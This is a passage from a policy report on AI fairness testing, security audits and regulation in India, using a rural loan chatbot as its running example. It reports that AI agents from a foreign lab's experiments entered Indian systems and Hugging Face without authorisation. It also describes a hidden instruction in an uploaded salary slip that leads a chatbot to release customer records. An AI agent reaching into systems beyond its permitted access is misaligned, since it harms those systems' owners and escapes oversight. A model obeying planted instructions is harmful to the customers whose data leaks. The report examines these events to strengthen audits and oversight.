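| Case 1, towns | 75 | 57 (76%) | 3 | 60 |
| Case 1, villages | 50 | 38 (76%) | 4 | 42 |
| Case 2, towns | 60 | 54 (90%) | 6 | 60 |
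| Case 2, villages | 60 | 36 (60%) | 6 | 42 |

In case 1, fewer villagers than townspeople can repay, perhaps because the monsoon failed, and the model approves good borrowers at the same rate in both places. In case 2, the two groups are equally creditworthy, but the model rejects 24 good borrowers from villages and 6 from towns. *Statistical parity difference*, which compares overall approval rates, is 0.18 in both cases. *Equal opportunity difference*, which compares approval rates among those who would repay, is 0 in case 1 and 0.30 in case 2. Whether the model passes can therefore depend on the measure chosen in step 2.

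The lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so it has to estimate the second column of the table from past loans. If its officers used to lend to villagers only on harsh terms, the defaults partly reflect those terms. Case 1 might not be fair either, since a lender could offer repayment after the harvest instead of refusing the loan. Neither measure includes people who never applied because a neighbour had been turned away.

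### From the measures to a rating

The Bias Index for an attribute is the root mean square of the distances between the measures and their ideal values:

BI = √[((*M*₁ − *I*₁)² + … + (*Mₙ* − *Iₙ*)²) / *n*],

where *M* is a measured value, *I* its ideal value and *n* the number of measures. With the two differences above, whose ideal value is zero, case 1 has an index of √[(0.18² + 0²) / 2] ≈ 0.13, and case 2 has √[(0.18² + 0.30²) / 2] ≈ 0.25.

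The Fairness Score is 1 minus the root mean square of the indices for all the attributes. If place is the only attribute, case 1 scores 0.87 and case 2 scores 0.75, which is the right order. But if the lender in case 2 also tests for sex, age and religion and finds no differences, its score rises to 1 − √(0.25² / 4) ≈ 0.88. That is slightly better than case 1's 0.87, although the model still refuses two in five good borrowers from villages. Anyone who relies on a rating should ask for the index of each attribute, and preferably for the approval figures behind it.

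*Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents a tool that carries out the whole procedure in a web dashboard. The questionnaire covers seven areas, from data to human oversight. The tool then calculates the measures with margins of error and writes a report in the format TEC's certification template requires. The IndiaAI Mission funded the tool, and Avinash Agarwal, who also co-wrote the proposal to extend the standard, works for the telecom department.

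The tool inverts the ratio, dividing the favoured group's rate by the other group's, so the lender's 0.70 becomes 0.60 / 0.42 = 1.43. Both ratios describe the same approvals, but 0.70 is 0.30 away from the ideal value of 1 and 1.43 is 0.43 away, so the direction changes the Bias Index. A report that gives a ratio has to state which group's rate is the numerator.

The ideal values have a more serious problem. Agarwal and colleagues describe the index as a comparison with ideal fairness, whereas Prakash and colleagues compare each model with a "fair" baseline model that they trained. Prakash and colleagues tried this on an American dataset about defendants and reoffending, and wrote that the baseline came closest to parity. Their published figures contradict this claim. If the index is measured from perfect parity, where 0 is a perfect score, the five values in their results give the baseline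 about 0.38 and the model they call racially biased about 0.18. If it is measured from the baseline, the baseline scores 0 and the other model about 0.20, which reverses the order. The values for one measure, equalised odds, are also too small to fit the paper's formula.

These faults are fixable, and publishing the formulas and results makes them visible. But a lender should not use the tool for a certificate until someone outside the team has checked it.

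Developers can assess themselves against the TEC standard or use an independent auditor, according to OpenGov Asia's *India Advancing Responsible AI* (2024). The score looks the same in both cases, so it does not show who did the assessment. It is unclear how many ratings have been issued. In January 2026, two and a half years after TEC published the standard, Prakash and colleagues wrote that practical tools for applying it were "largely absent", and described theirs as India's first open-source one. The lack of tools suggests that few firms had used the standard, though a competent statistician could do the calculations in a spreadsheet.

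### Robustness and incident records

TEC has also worked on robustness, which is whether a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unusual or hostile. For the loan chatbot, a robustness test might check that the advice stays the same when a farmer misspells "instalment" or writes 50,000 as "50 hazaar". *MeitY and DoT working on projects for fair AI development* (2024) reported that TEC had proposed a voluntary standard for telecom networks and digital infrastructure and had invited comments until 15 December 2024. It is unclear whether a finished standard followed, so a buyer should see the document and its number before accepting a claim of compliance.

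The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) has completed a standard for recording AI incidents in telecoms. Its head, Syed Tausif Abbas, described the standard at the February 2026 summit (Digital Watch, *AI Automation in Telecom*, 2026). Operators fill in about 30 main fields, including the technology, the harm, the severity and, if known, the cause. Abbas said that use was voluntary and that the standard offered no remedies. TEC notified it under the Telecommunications Act on 17 April (Telecommunication Engineering Centre, 2026). This gave the standard legal recognition, but it is not clear that it requires operators to report incidents.

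Records of AI failures could improve the tests. If ten operators each log a billing chatbot that misreads Odia numerals, a standards committee has good reason to add them to a robustness test. But this depends on companies reporting their failures, and under a voluntary scheme they have a strong incentive not to report embarrassing ones.

### Industry groups and private testers

Nasscom has published guidelines on generative AI (2023) and a playbook for developers (2024). It also founded the Data Security Council of India, which trains and certifies privacy assessors. In 2021 the Council produced a handbook on data protection for AI developers with German development funding. None of these is a test of a chatbot. A developer can follow the playbook without showing anyone the results, and a certificate in privacy assessment covers the assessor's knowledge.

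Companies can read the industry associations' guidance for free, while member firms pay for much of the associations' work. Member funding helps make the advice practical, but an association is unlikely to write rules that many of its members would fail. Downloads and launch events are weak evidence that companies use the guidance. Better evidence would be a case in which a named company tested a product, found a fault and delayed its release because of the code.

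Trade associations also influence official standards. In its comments on TEC's draft fairness standard, nasscom (2023) supported the approach because companies needed uniform measures. BSA, a software group whose members include Adobe, agreed that the public should be assured that developers have thoroughly checked systems that could unlawfully discriminate. Supporting a voluntary standard commits a company to very little, but the industry evidently did not object to a fairness standard in principle.

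Private testing firms, such as Padmanabhuni's company AiEnsured in India, sell their services to the companies whose systems they test. The customer normally decides which system to submit and keeps the report, so the public is more likely to see a pass than a failure. A strict tester may also lose business to a more lenient one. For management certificates, accreditation partly counters this pressure, because a careless certifier risks losing its status. NABCB's AI criteria do not cover firms that test chatbots by attacking them, so buyers have to judge those firms' skill themselves.

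A bank could reduce the conflict by having its audit committee, rather than the product team, hire the tester, and by promising in advance to give the full report to the RBI. Several banks could also share the cost of one Hindi test set and have the same laboratory run it on all their chatbots.

### Do certificates reward paperwork?

Critics of certification object that it rewards firms for producing documents. A large bank has staff who can write a policy for every clause, while a start-up with a better chatbot may not have 3 lakh rupees to spare for certification. Once customers accept the certificate as proof of safety, a certified firm also has less reason to pay for tests that might expose problems.

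The objection is strong against using a management certificate as evidence about a product, but weaker against the management standard itself. Written duties and records of complaints, though also paperwork, get errors corrected. If a tester reports the flat-rate error and nobody at the lender is responsible for the chatbot, nobody may act on the report, and the chatbot may keep recommending the more expensive loan.

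Keeping standards voluntary also avoids tying companies to immature methods. If the government had made TEC's fairness standard compulsory in July 2023, companies would have had to use a method designed for tabular data just as many of them were moving to chatbots. Buyers can still make a voluntary standard binding through their contracts. For example, a state government buying an AI farming assistant could require a particular test and refuse to pay if the assistant fails.

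India already requires official testing and certification of telecom equipment, mainly for electromagnetic interference, safety and conventional security. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) proposes adding fairness and robustness tests for equipment that uses AI. Laboratories have long agreed on how to measure interference, but they have no comparable agreement on how to measure the fairness of a language model in Bhojpuri. Without one, a compulsory fairness test would produce more certificates that may not show whether a system is fair.

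It would be sensible to develop product tests first, try them in contracts and then make the reliable ones compulsory for risky uses such as credit. LITD 30 and TEC could start with a joint standard for financial chatbots that sets the languages, the number of questions, the checks on the judge and the pass mark. Meanwhile, a lender with a small budget should probably pay for a test before a certificate. Two Hindi-speaking loan officers could write and mark 200 questions in a couple of weeks, at a guess for a lakh of rupees, and they would almost certainly catch the flat-rate error.

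## Audits and the power to require them

A lender can buy a test of its chatbot at any time, but one that isn't worried about the chatbot will probably wait until somebody with the power to order a test does so. On 4 November 2026, CERT-In issued guidelines on AI security audits for government and private organisations in every sector. They are worded like a general order, but their legal force is doubtful.

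### Four tiers and nine domains

Under the guidelines, an organisation sorts its AI systems into four risk tiers: low, moderate, high and critical. According to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026), the main factors are the severity of a security incident, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity, scale and exposure of the data, and whether the organisation could recover or restore the data afterwards.

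Auditors examine the same nine domains in every tier, including governance, data quality and privacy, model risk, bias and fairness, and explainability. The tier affects how deep, frequent and independent the audit must be, and how much documentation and human oversight the system needs. (Business Standard reports that the depth of the audit decides the tier, but that would require an organisation to complete an audit before knowing which one it needed.) An auditor might only read the developer's own bias tests for a low-risk system, but run thousands of paired loan applications through a critical one.

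This is a wide range for a security agency. CERT-In argues that organisations need technical testing as well as ethical principles and conventional security controls. The farmer with the flat-rate loan could benefit, because an auditor who has to examine model risk has a reason to check the loan calculations.

Organisations must also keep logs for 180 days and synchronise the clocks of all their AI components. Without synchronised clocks, an investigator could not, for example, connect a salary slip with a hidden instruction, uploaded at 2.04 pm, to the customer database's release of 300 records at 2.05.

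Such audits could have prevented some of the damage CERT-In disclosed in October, because security auditors routinely look for well-known gaps like those described in Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026).

### Who may audit

The rules about auditors come mainly from an older document, the general audit guidelines that CERT-In (2025) issued on 25 July 2025. Aryan (2025), in *Cert-In Makes Annual Cybersecurity Audit Mandatory for Firms*, reported that the guidelines require organisations with digital systems to undergo an outside security audit at least once a year, and that sector regulators may demand more. The auditors must come from firms on CERT-In's approved list (*CERT-In issues unified cyber security audit rules*). The guidelines already applied to AI. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva describes an "AI system audit" that covers security, ethics, transparency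 and data integrity.

The 2025 guidelines address some of private testers' conflicts of interest. According to Mondaq's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence*, an auditor's pay must not depend on the result, and the report must reach CERT-In within five days. A lender therefore cannot keep a bad report from CERT-In, although its customers still will not see it.

Organisations must check the credentials of each person on the audit team and refuse freelancers and last-minute replacements. For critical or widely used applications, Lexplosion's *The New CERT-In Audit Guidelines* describes contracts of two to three years, which let auditors learn a system and follow it through several model changes. But the organisation still picks the auditor, who may become more lenient as renewal approaches.

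A shortage of suitable auditors may be a bigger problem. Most people on a list of security firms know how to break into a server, but far fewer know how to test a Hindi chatbot for caste bias. The government has launched CSPAI, a certification for AI security professionals, according to *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. That should help with attacks on models, but a certified professional may still not understand lending terms such as "flat rate". For the loan chatbot, a sensible team would include a security specialist, a statistician and someone who has worked in lending.

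### The loan chatbot's audit, step by step

The lender must first choose a tier. Its chatbot gives advice but cannot approve a loan, so its autonomy is low, but it reads uploaded salary slips, which are sensitive data. "Moderate" seems about right, though "high" would be safer if the lender lets the chatbot open customers' loan files. The bank's agent that approved loans by itself belongs in "high" or "critical".

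Other people could reasonably place the chatbot in a different tier, and the lender has a financial reason to choose a low one. The factors also concern security incidents and data, so a chatbot that costs thousands of farmers money without leaking any records could be placed in a low tier and get a shallow audit.

An audit that followed the general 2025 workflow and the new domains might go like this:

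1. The auditors and the lender agree on the scope. It should include the written instructions, the product list, the upload feature and the connection to the foreign lab's model, because a fault in any of them can reach the farmer.
2. The auditors list every component and compare the list with what is running. They may find an old version of the chatbot that still answers on a forgotten web address.
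3. They attack the system, for example with hidden instructions in salary slips, and look for passwords in shared settings files.
4. They check the advice. They draw chats from the logs, put their own questions to the chatbot, and change names and sexes to see whether the answers change.
5. They grade each finding by severity and send in the report.
6. The lender fixes the faults, and the auditors repeat the tests that failed.

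The fourth step depends heavily on how the auditors choose the chats. Say the logs hold 40,000 conversations. One in 200 compares a flat rate with a reducing-balance rate, which makes 200, and the chatbot gets 70 of those wrong. A random sample of 1,000 chats would contain 1.75 of the wrong ones on average. The chance that it contains none is about

(1 − 70 / 40,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.17,

so one careful audit in six would miss the error completely. If the auditors search the logs for the word "flat", in Hindi and Roman letters, they should find nearly all 200 in a few minutes. They have to know that the word is worth searching for, which is why the team needs someone from lending.

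The logs also only have to be kept for 180 days, less than half the period an annual audit covers. If the chatbot started giving the wrong advice in January and the lab's new model fixed it in May, an auditor who arrived in December might find no trace of the problem, even though the farmers would still be repaying their twelve-month loans. A lender can keep its logs for longer, and for financial advice it should keep them at least until the loan ends.

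Grading is also difficult. CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws, measures damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and data. Bad advice from a chatbot that works as designed damages none of these, so the auditors would need a separate scale, perhaps based on rupees lost per customer.

The lender will struggle most with CERT-In's requirement that training data, configurations, prompts and system changes be "traced and independently verified throughout the AI lifecycle". It can show its own prompts and changes, but it has never seen the foreign lab's training data and may not notice if the lab alters the model behind the same product name. Mondaq's *CERT-In's AI Cybersecurity Blueprint* describes a partial remedy in CERT-In's advice of May 2026, an "AI bill of materials" that lists a system's components and where they came from, backed by contractual controls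 on suppliers. The lender's contract could, for example, name the exact model version and require 30 days' notice of a change. The auditor could then rerun the loan questions before the switch, although the training data would still be unavailable.

### No discount for small firms

CERT-In gives smaller firms and start-ups no exemptions or relaxed standards for high-risk and critical systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). The agency is more lenient on general security, and its website offers small and medium-sized enterprises a separate list of 15 "elemental" controls.

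The strict rule makes sense from the customer's side. An identity document stolen from a start-up does the same damage as one stolen from a large bank, and attackers often enter a large company through a small supplier. A size exemption would also give banks a reason to move their riskiest systems into small subsidiaries.

But audits have fixed costs. If a thorough audit costs 10 lakh rupees (an invented figure), a lender with 2,000 borrowers pays 500 rupees per borrower, while a bank with two million pays half a rupee. The small lender may drop the chatbot, call it "moderate", or buy the cheapest audit on the approved list. Shared audits would reduce this cost without lowering the standard. If thirty small lenders use the same vendor's chatbot, one team could test the common parts, and each lender would pay only for a check of its own product list and settings.

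### Can CERT-In make anyone do this?

Hindustan Times also reported that the AI guidelines do not state their legal basis, when they start to apply, or the consequences of ignoring them. The omission is serious because the Information Technology Act gives CERT-In powers of different strength.

Section 70B of the Act allows the agency to issue guidelines and advisories on security practice, call for information, and give directions to companies. Refusing to provide the information or disobeying a direction is an offence punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to one crore rupees, or both. The Act sets no such penalty for disregarding a guideline.

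The 2025 guidelines state their authority. AZB & Partners (2025), a law firm, linked them to CERT-In's power to give directions under section 70B and to 2013 rules under which the agency provides security assurance and audit services. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, refers to the national agencies' "binding directions and guidelines", treating directions and guidelines alike. However, the commentary on Mondaq found no statutory rule-making basis for CERT-In's AI blueprint of May 2026. The November guidelines look more like the blueprint in this respect, though a court could disagree.

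Some of the guidelines' requirements are binding anyway, because the six-hour reports, 180-day logs and synchronised clocks also appear in the directions CERT-In issued under section 70B in 2022. Those directions already listed attacks on AI systems as reportable incidents. A lender therefore risks prosecution if it hides an attack on its chatbot, but probably not if it only fails to sort its systems into tiers, at least under these guidelines alone. Public bodies may have less choice about audits, since Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe them as mandatory for AI in government systems and critical sectors.

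At present, careful firms pay for an audit that their competitors can skip. The agency could close this gap quickly by reissuing the audit requirement as a direction with a start date. It may be waiting until there are enough auditors, which would be reasonable, but then it should say that this is the reason.

A direction would be less effective against foreign labs. The Act covers offences committed abroad if they involve a computer in India, and CERT-In said in 2022 that its directions apply to foreign companies that serve Indian users. On that reading, CERT-In could order a lab whose agents had entered an Indian system to hand over the records, but it would have trouble enforcing the order against a company with no staff or assets in the country. Its powers concern cybersecurity, so they would be a poor basis for demanding a test of whether an unreleased model can help someone make a biological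 weapon.

### Banks, telecoms and medicine

Sector regulators have stronger powers, but over fewer companies. Not all of their rules are binding, and not all call for testing by an outsider.

| Sector and instrument | Does it bind? | Does it call for outside testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom: TRAI's draft framework, October 2026 | No, as a draft | Its policies, committees and incident reports are not tests |
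| Banking: report of the RBI's committee on AI, August 2025 | No, as a committee's advice | Recommends outside audits for high-risk or complex uses |
| Banking: RBI rules on security testing and outsourcing | Yes | Requires security tests and a right to audit suppliers |
| Insurance: IRDAI's cybersecurity policy | Yes | Requires yearly security tests, which do not cover advice |
| Medicine: Medical Devices Rules, 2017 | Yes | Requires evidence before sale, with official or outside review for most classes |

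TRAI, the telecom regulator, proposes that boards adopt AI policies and that companies set up safety committees and report incidents. Like the management duties in ISO/IEC 42001, these can be met without testing the AI system itself, for example by asking a billing chatbot questions in Odia. Incident reports are more promising because they could supply test questions, and a compulsory scheme would overcome companies' reluctance to report embarrassing failures.

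Pushpak Bhattacharyya of IIT Bombay, one of the researchers behind BharatBBQ, chaired the RBI's committee. Its report went further, recommending a board-approved AI policy, an inventory of AI systems, red teaming, incident reports and audits whose depth depends on risk. All of these would suit the loan chatbot, but the RBI can't punish a lender for ignoring a recommendation until it puts that recommendation into a direction.

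The RBI's binding rules are less specific to AI. Narayanan and colleagues report that banks must periodically run penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in, on all critical systems, and that insurers must do so every year and close high-risk gaps within a month. The repair deadline is a useful addition to the duty to test. But these tests only cover security, so a chatbot can pass them and still recommend the wrong loan.

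The RBI's directions on outsourcing, in force since October 2023, matter more for the foreign lab. A bank or larger finance company that outsources important IT services must have a contract that lets both it and the RBI audit the supplier. If the RBI treats a lab's model as such a service, the lender could claim a right to some access. But the directions also let a lender rely on the supplier's internationally recognised certificates instead of doing its own audit, which is a large loophole. The lab could answer a request for access with its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which does not show how the model handles interest rates.

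Medicine has the strictest system. Since 2020 India has regulated software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, classed from A to D by risk. Makers need a licence for most devices, and a device with no approved equivalent generally needs a clinical investigation. Foreign developers need an import licence. India therefore already requires some foreign AI companies to produce evidence before they can sell there.

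The medical rules depend on the purpose the maker declares. A program sold for finding tuberculosis on chest X-rays is a medical device. A general chatbot probably is not, even if patients show it the same X-rays and it gives the same answers to many more people. A licence also applies to the version the regulator assessed. General models have thousands of uses and change every few months, so licensing each use and version would be very hard.

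### From "no new law" to a consultation paper

In April 2023 MeitY told Parliament it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. But on 1 March 2024 it issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected, and lawyers asked which legal provision allowed the ministry to demand this. On 15 March a new advisory dropped the permission requirement and asked for labels warning users of possible errors.

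The episode helps explain the caution that followed. When the ministry set up the committee for the Governance Guidelines in July 2025, it told the committee to draw on existing laws, according to the Press Information Bureau. These instructions therefore partly determined the committee's conclusion that India needed no separate AI law for now.

The position began to change in 2026, when AIGEG began considering a single legal framework for AI developers. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper, but it had not appeared by 6 December. Hindustan Times reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced models.

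The excuse is partly fair, since a paper drafted in early October would have missed CERT-In's disclosure of the break-ins a week later. But advanced models will keep developing, and if the ministry waits for each new one, it will never publish the paper. It could publish questions now and add to them later, because a consultation is meant to collect views on things the government has not settled.

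A consultation paper is not binding, and how long it takes to turn one into an enforceable rule depends on the legal route. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, and the ministry issued the rules needed to apply it 27 months later, in November 2025. Making rules under an existing Act can be much faster. The ministry published draft rules on labelling AI-generated content in October 2025 and finalised them in February 2026. To require incident reports from labs by mid-2027, India will probably have to use the Information Technology Act. Creating a regulator with powers over models would almost certainly require a new statute.

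### Who should have to test what

Padmanabhuni proposes a regulator with power over frontier AI, and Ravindran and Joshi call for independent checks. Both proposals respond to a conflict of interest inside the lab. The company that tests a frontier model has spent heavily on it and wants to sell it, and customers cannot repeat the most important tests because they lack access. The model can also harm people who never chose to use it, as happened when stray agents entered Indian systems.

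One objection to requiring tests by law is that India lacks the testers to run them and the leverage to enforce them. The national institute may not have been formally set up, and a law requiring tests that nobody can run would lead to delays or approvals without proper checks. If a lab refused, India's main sanction would be to block the model, which would immediately hurt Indian firms. But India is one of the largest markets for these products, so a lab would lose a lot by leaving, and both sides would probably prefer a modest testing requirement to a confrontation.

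The powers Padmanabhuni wants for the regulator also differ in how much they would have helped with the October cases. A power to delay a model's release in India could not have stopped the agents, because an unreleased model can still reach Indian servers over the internet. A power to investigate would have been useful straight away, because CERT-In could have asked which systems the agents entered, what they copied, whether the lab had deleted the copies and what had changed since. This is a good reason to start with investigation and compulsory notice. Tests before release could follow once India has people to run them.

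Mangalwedhe would bind only companies that deploy AI in sensitive areas such as credit. A model that is harmless in a recipe app may do harm in a loan chatbot, so it makes sense to attach the duty to the use. Indian courts also have jurisdiction over Indian deployers. Testing the finished chatbot can also catch mistakes in the lender's instructions or product list that no test at the lab would reveal.

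This approach puts a heavy burden on companies that know little about the model. If 50 lenders build on one model with a weakness in Hindi arithmetic, each has to discover it separately, and at 10 lakh rupees per audit they would spend 5 crore on heavily overlapping work. Mangalwedhe could answer that lenders under a binding duty will demand better evidence from the lab. A large bank might get it, but the lender in Uttar Pradesh has no bargaining power unless the RBI insists on the same terms for everyone. Binding rules on deployment would also have done nothing about agents that entered Indian systems from a lab's own experiments.

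MeitY officials have preferred to leave AI to the sector regulators and existing law. The RBI understands loans, the drug regulator understands clinical evidence, and both can already penalise companies. A general AI regulator would need years to build the same expertise, and might write a single rule for medical and lending AI that suits neither. The ministry's March 2024 advisory, which was broad, hastily written and later withdrawn, shows how such a rule can fail.

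Sector regulation leaves gaps, however. Most private employers and most companies that sell tutoring apps or farming advice have no sector regulator that could order a test of their software. CERT-In covers all of them, but mainly for security. No sector regulator supervises the foreign lab either, and if the RBI, IRDAI and TRAI each asked it for evidence about the same model, they might get three different answers. AIGEG, the coordinating group, should prevent this, but none of these regulators has a seat on it.

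The three positions are easier to combine than their supporters suggest, because they concern different companies. The RBI could require lenders to test finished chatbots in the languages they offer, and extend its audit rights to models. CERT-In could turn its audit guidelines into a direction for high-risk and critical systems, with a date that gives auditors time to train. For labs that serve Indian customers, three binding duties would be enough to begin with: giving prompt notice when their systems enter Indian networks, answering CERT-In's questions, and giving warning before they change a model that Indian services depend on. India could take all these steps without judging frontier models before release.

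Reporting duties would still rely on the labs to detect and describe their own failures. OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents had done at Hugging Face, and a reporting deadline would not have made it notice sooner. Only someone with evaluator access could check a lab's account independently. Until a law compels labs to grant that access, India has to negotiate for it.

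## What foreign AI labs have promised and built with Indian partners

A foreign lab can respond to India's requests with a speech, a pledge, a research grant, a contract or a signed agreement with the government. Press releases tend to call all of these "partnerships", but Indian testers get much more from some than from others.

### Five kinds of arrangement

Suppose the lab behind the lender's chatbot hears about the flat-rate error and wants to show that it takes Indian borrowers seriously.

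A foreign AI lab could make a *public statement of intent*. For example, its chief executive might tell a conference that he hopes to work with India on financial advice. Nobody can hold him to this, because he has not said what the lab will do, when, or with whom.

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise to do something definite, such as publishing a model's score on Hindi loan questions by March. The lab can break it without a legal penalty, but everyone can see that it has. A promise without a date or a measurable result is hard to check, so it has little value.

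Under a *research grant*, the lab gives money, computing power or free use of its models to outside researchers, such as a university group that studies loan advice. The researchers normally choose their own methods and publish their findings, although they may hope for another grant from the lab.

Under a *paid evaluation contract*, the lab orders specific work, such as 500 questions about loans written by Hindi speakers, and usually owns the results. Only the lab and its contractor can enforce the contract in court, so an outsider such as a farmer cannot use it to see the scores.

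An *agreement with a government* names a public body and sets out what each side will provide, such as access to a model before release. It need not be legally binding. Even a memorandum gives officials a named contact and a text to cite if the lab stops cooperating.

The table sorts the main Indian cases. The terms of most of them are unclear, so the sorting is an interpretation.

| Arrangement | Closest class | What outsiders get |
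|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stated wish to test models with India | Statement of intent | Nothing so far |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Voluntary commitment | Usage statistics, due by the 2027 summit |
| Microsoft's work on the MLCommons safety benchmark | Voluntary commitment, through a consortium | A benchmark for researchers |
| Google's funding of Project Vaani | Research grant | Speech data |
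| Samiksha, by Microsoft Research, Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project | Research grant, loosely | A method, a paper and a leaderboard |
| Anthropic's evaluations with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project | Paid contract, probably | Test items, which Anthropic intends to publish |
| OpenAI's IndQA | In-house work with outside experts, closest to a paid contract | Scores |

None of these is an agreement with the Indian government to test models, of the kind that exists in Australia and Singapore.

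### The New Delhi commitments

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit. *The Big Picture* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists seven foreign companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian developers (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket) as signatories. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* gives the same names without Amazon and Cohere. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw called twelve people to the stage by their first names, so The Asia Group's list of eleven may be missing one company.

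Some accounts describe four commitments because Vaishnaw, according to the transcript, said there were two but then listed four. The last two repeated parts of the second.

*What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026) describes one commitment under which companies are to publish statistics on how people use their AI systems, either directly or through international collaborations. The statistics are to come from anonymised and aggregated data and are meant to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and productivity. The Asia Group gives the deadline as the next AI summit, which Switzerland plans to host in Geneva in 2027.

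The other commitment concerns evaluation in many languages. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) quotes the ministry's description of companies and governments working together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages and cultures. Signatories keep "flexibility" in their tools and methods. None of the published summaries gives a deadline, a list of languages or a minimum number of questions for this commitment.

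This flexibility makes the commitment easy to meet, but it also makes labs' results hard to compare. Each of the eleven signatories could run a different test, and the results wouldn't show a lender which of two labs' models is better for a Hindi chatbot. The ministry also describes the aim as the "effectiveness" of AI systems, so a lab could fully meet the commitment by testing its model's knowledge of Tamil literature, without ever checking whether the model gives Tamil speakers more dangerous answers than English speakers.

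The usage statistics have an economic purpose, but they could also help testers choose what to test. If a lab reported that one in fifty of its Hindi conversations concerned credit, there would be a strong case for a benchmark on loans. The lab would first have to break the figures down by country, language and subject. Even then, they would measure only how often people ask about loans, not how often the model picks the wrong loan.

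### Reporting, and what has come out since

The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a questionnaire for AI developers that grew out of talks among the G7 countries. Companies can submit reports at any time under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes them. Brookings, an American think tank, found that the format makes the reports hard to compare and that companies' claims need stronger verification. A lab could report that it "tests in Indian languages" without giving the model version, the number of prompts or the failures.

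It is unclear whether any signatory has reported specifically on the New Delhi commitments. Their usage statistics are not due until the Geneva summit, which has not happened yet.

Some companies have published the type of data they pledged. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its programming tool, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. But Anthropic was already studying how people use its models through its Economic Index, and Microsoft was already publishing reports on the spread of AI. Two days before Vaishnaw's announcement, Smith and Crampton (2026), Microsoft's president and its head of responsible AI, wrote in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* that the company was contributing usage data to a forthcoming World Bank index. So at least two signatories pledged something they were largely doing already. To find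 out whether the pledge changed their behaviour, the ministry would need to compare what each company publishes about India by the Geneva summit with what it published before February 2026.

### A retreat from Seoul?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They also promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls the New Delhi commitments a retreat from these promises. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, made a similar complaint to Nolan (2026) in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New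 Delhi Declaration*. He said people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but the official outcome did not include these subjects.

This describes the summits' priorities correctly. But all seven foreign companies on The Asia Group's list had also signed in Seoul, and the New Delhi commitments don't release them from those promises, so on paper they now have more duties than before. None of the four Indian developers was among the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul. Vaishnaw could have asked them to sign the Seoul text too, which would have cost the government nothing and given the IndiaAI Safety Institute a safety framework to examine for each publicly funded model.

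The companies also fell short of their Seoul promises. IAPS notes that several signatories had still not published the promised frameworks, and that their record on outside evaluation was uneven. More modest promises could do more good if companies kept them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, told Nolan it was a good sign that any commitments existed, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

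### Samiksha and the people who write the questions

Karya is an Indian organisation that pays people on low incomes to record speech, label data and judge AI models' answers. It had signed up 134,565 workers by January 2026, according to Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025). Its partners in 2025 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research, OpenAI and the Indian government, so one organisation handles much of the labs' local evaluation work.

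The best-documented example is Samiksha, which Karya built with Microsoft Research and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that promotes public participation in AI. Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* describes the method:

1. Researchers interview civil society organisations, each of which knows a field such as health care, education or farming. The interviews produce a list of topics and principles.
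2. Karya's workers use the list to write questions in their own languages, as people in their area might ask them.
3. The researchers put the questions to several leading and open models.
4. Workers see different models' answers to the same question and choose the better one, considering clarity, relevance, accuracy and conciseness.
5. Experts in the field check a sample of these judgements.

The project produced at least 20,000 questions in 11 languages and about 100,000 human judgements. The partners give different figures for the questions, with the Collective Intelligence Project reporting more than 25,000 in six fields and Karya more than 20,000 in four.

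This is a good way to get realistic questions, such as ones that mix Hindi and English in one sentence.

The method is less reliable for finding dangerous answers, because choosing the better of two answers does not show that either is good. If workers preferred model A's answer to model B's on 120 of 200 loan questions, a leaderboard would give A a win rate of 60 per cent, whether both models had recommended the more expensive loan in 50 cases or in none. A borrower who does not know the difference between flat and reducing rates could also prefer a wrong answer because it is warm and fluent and the correct one is stiff. The experts' check is supposed to catch such errors, provided that the sample includes enough loan questions.

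Pay could also affect how carefully workers compare answers. Karya has paid its workers about 3.2 million dollars for 65 million tasks, or roughly five cents each. Many of those tasks were presumably quick, such as reading a sentence aloud. Comparing two long answers about a loan takes several minutes, so people paid by the task have a reason to skim unless the rate accounts for the extra time.

### A question about domestic violence

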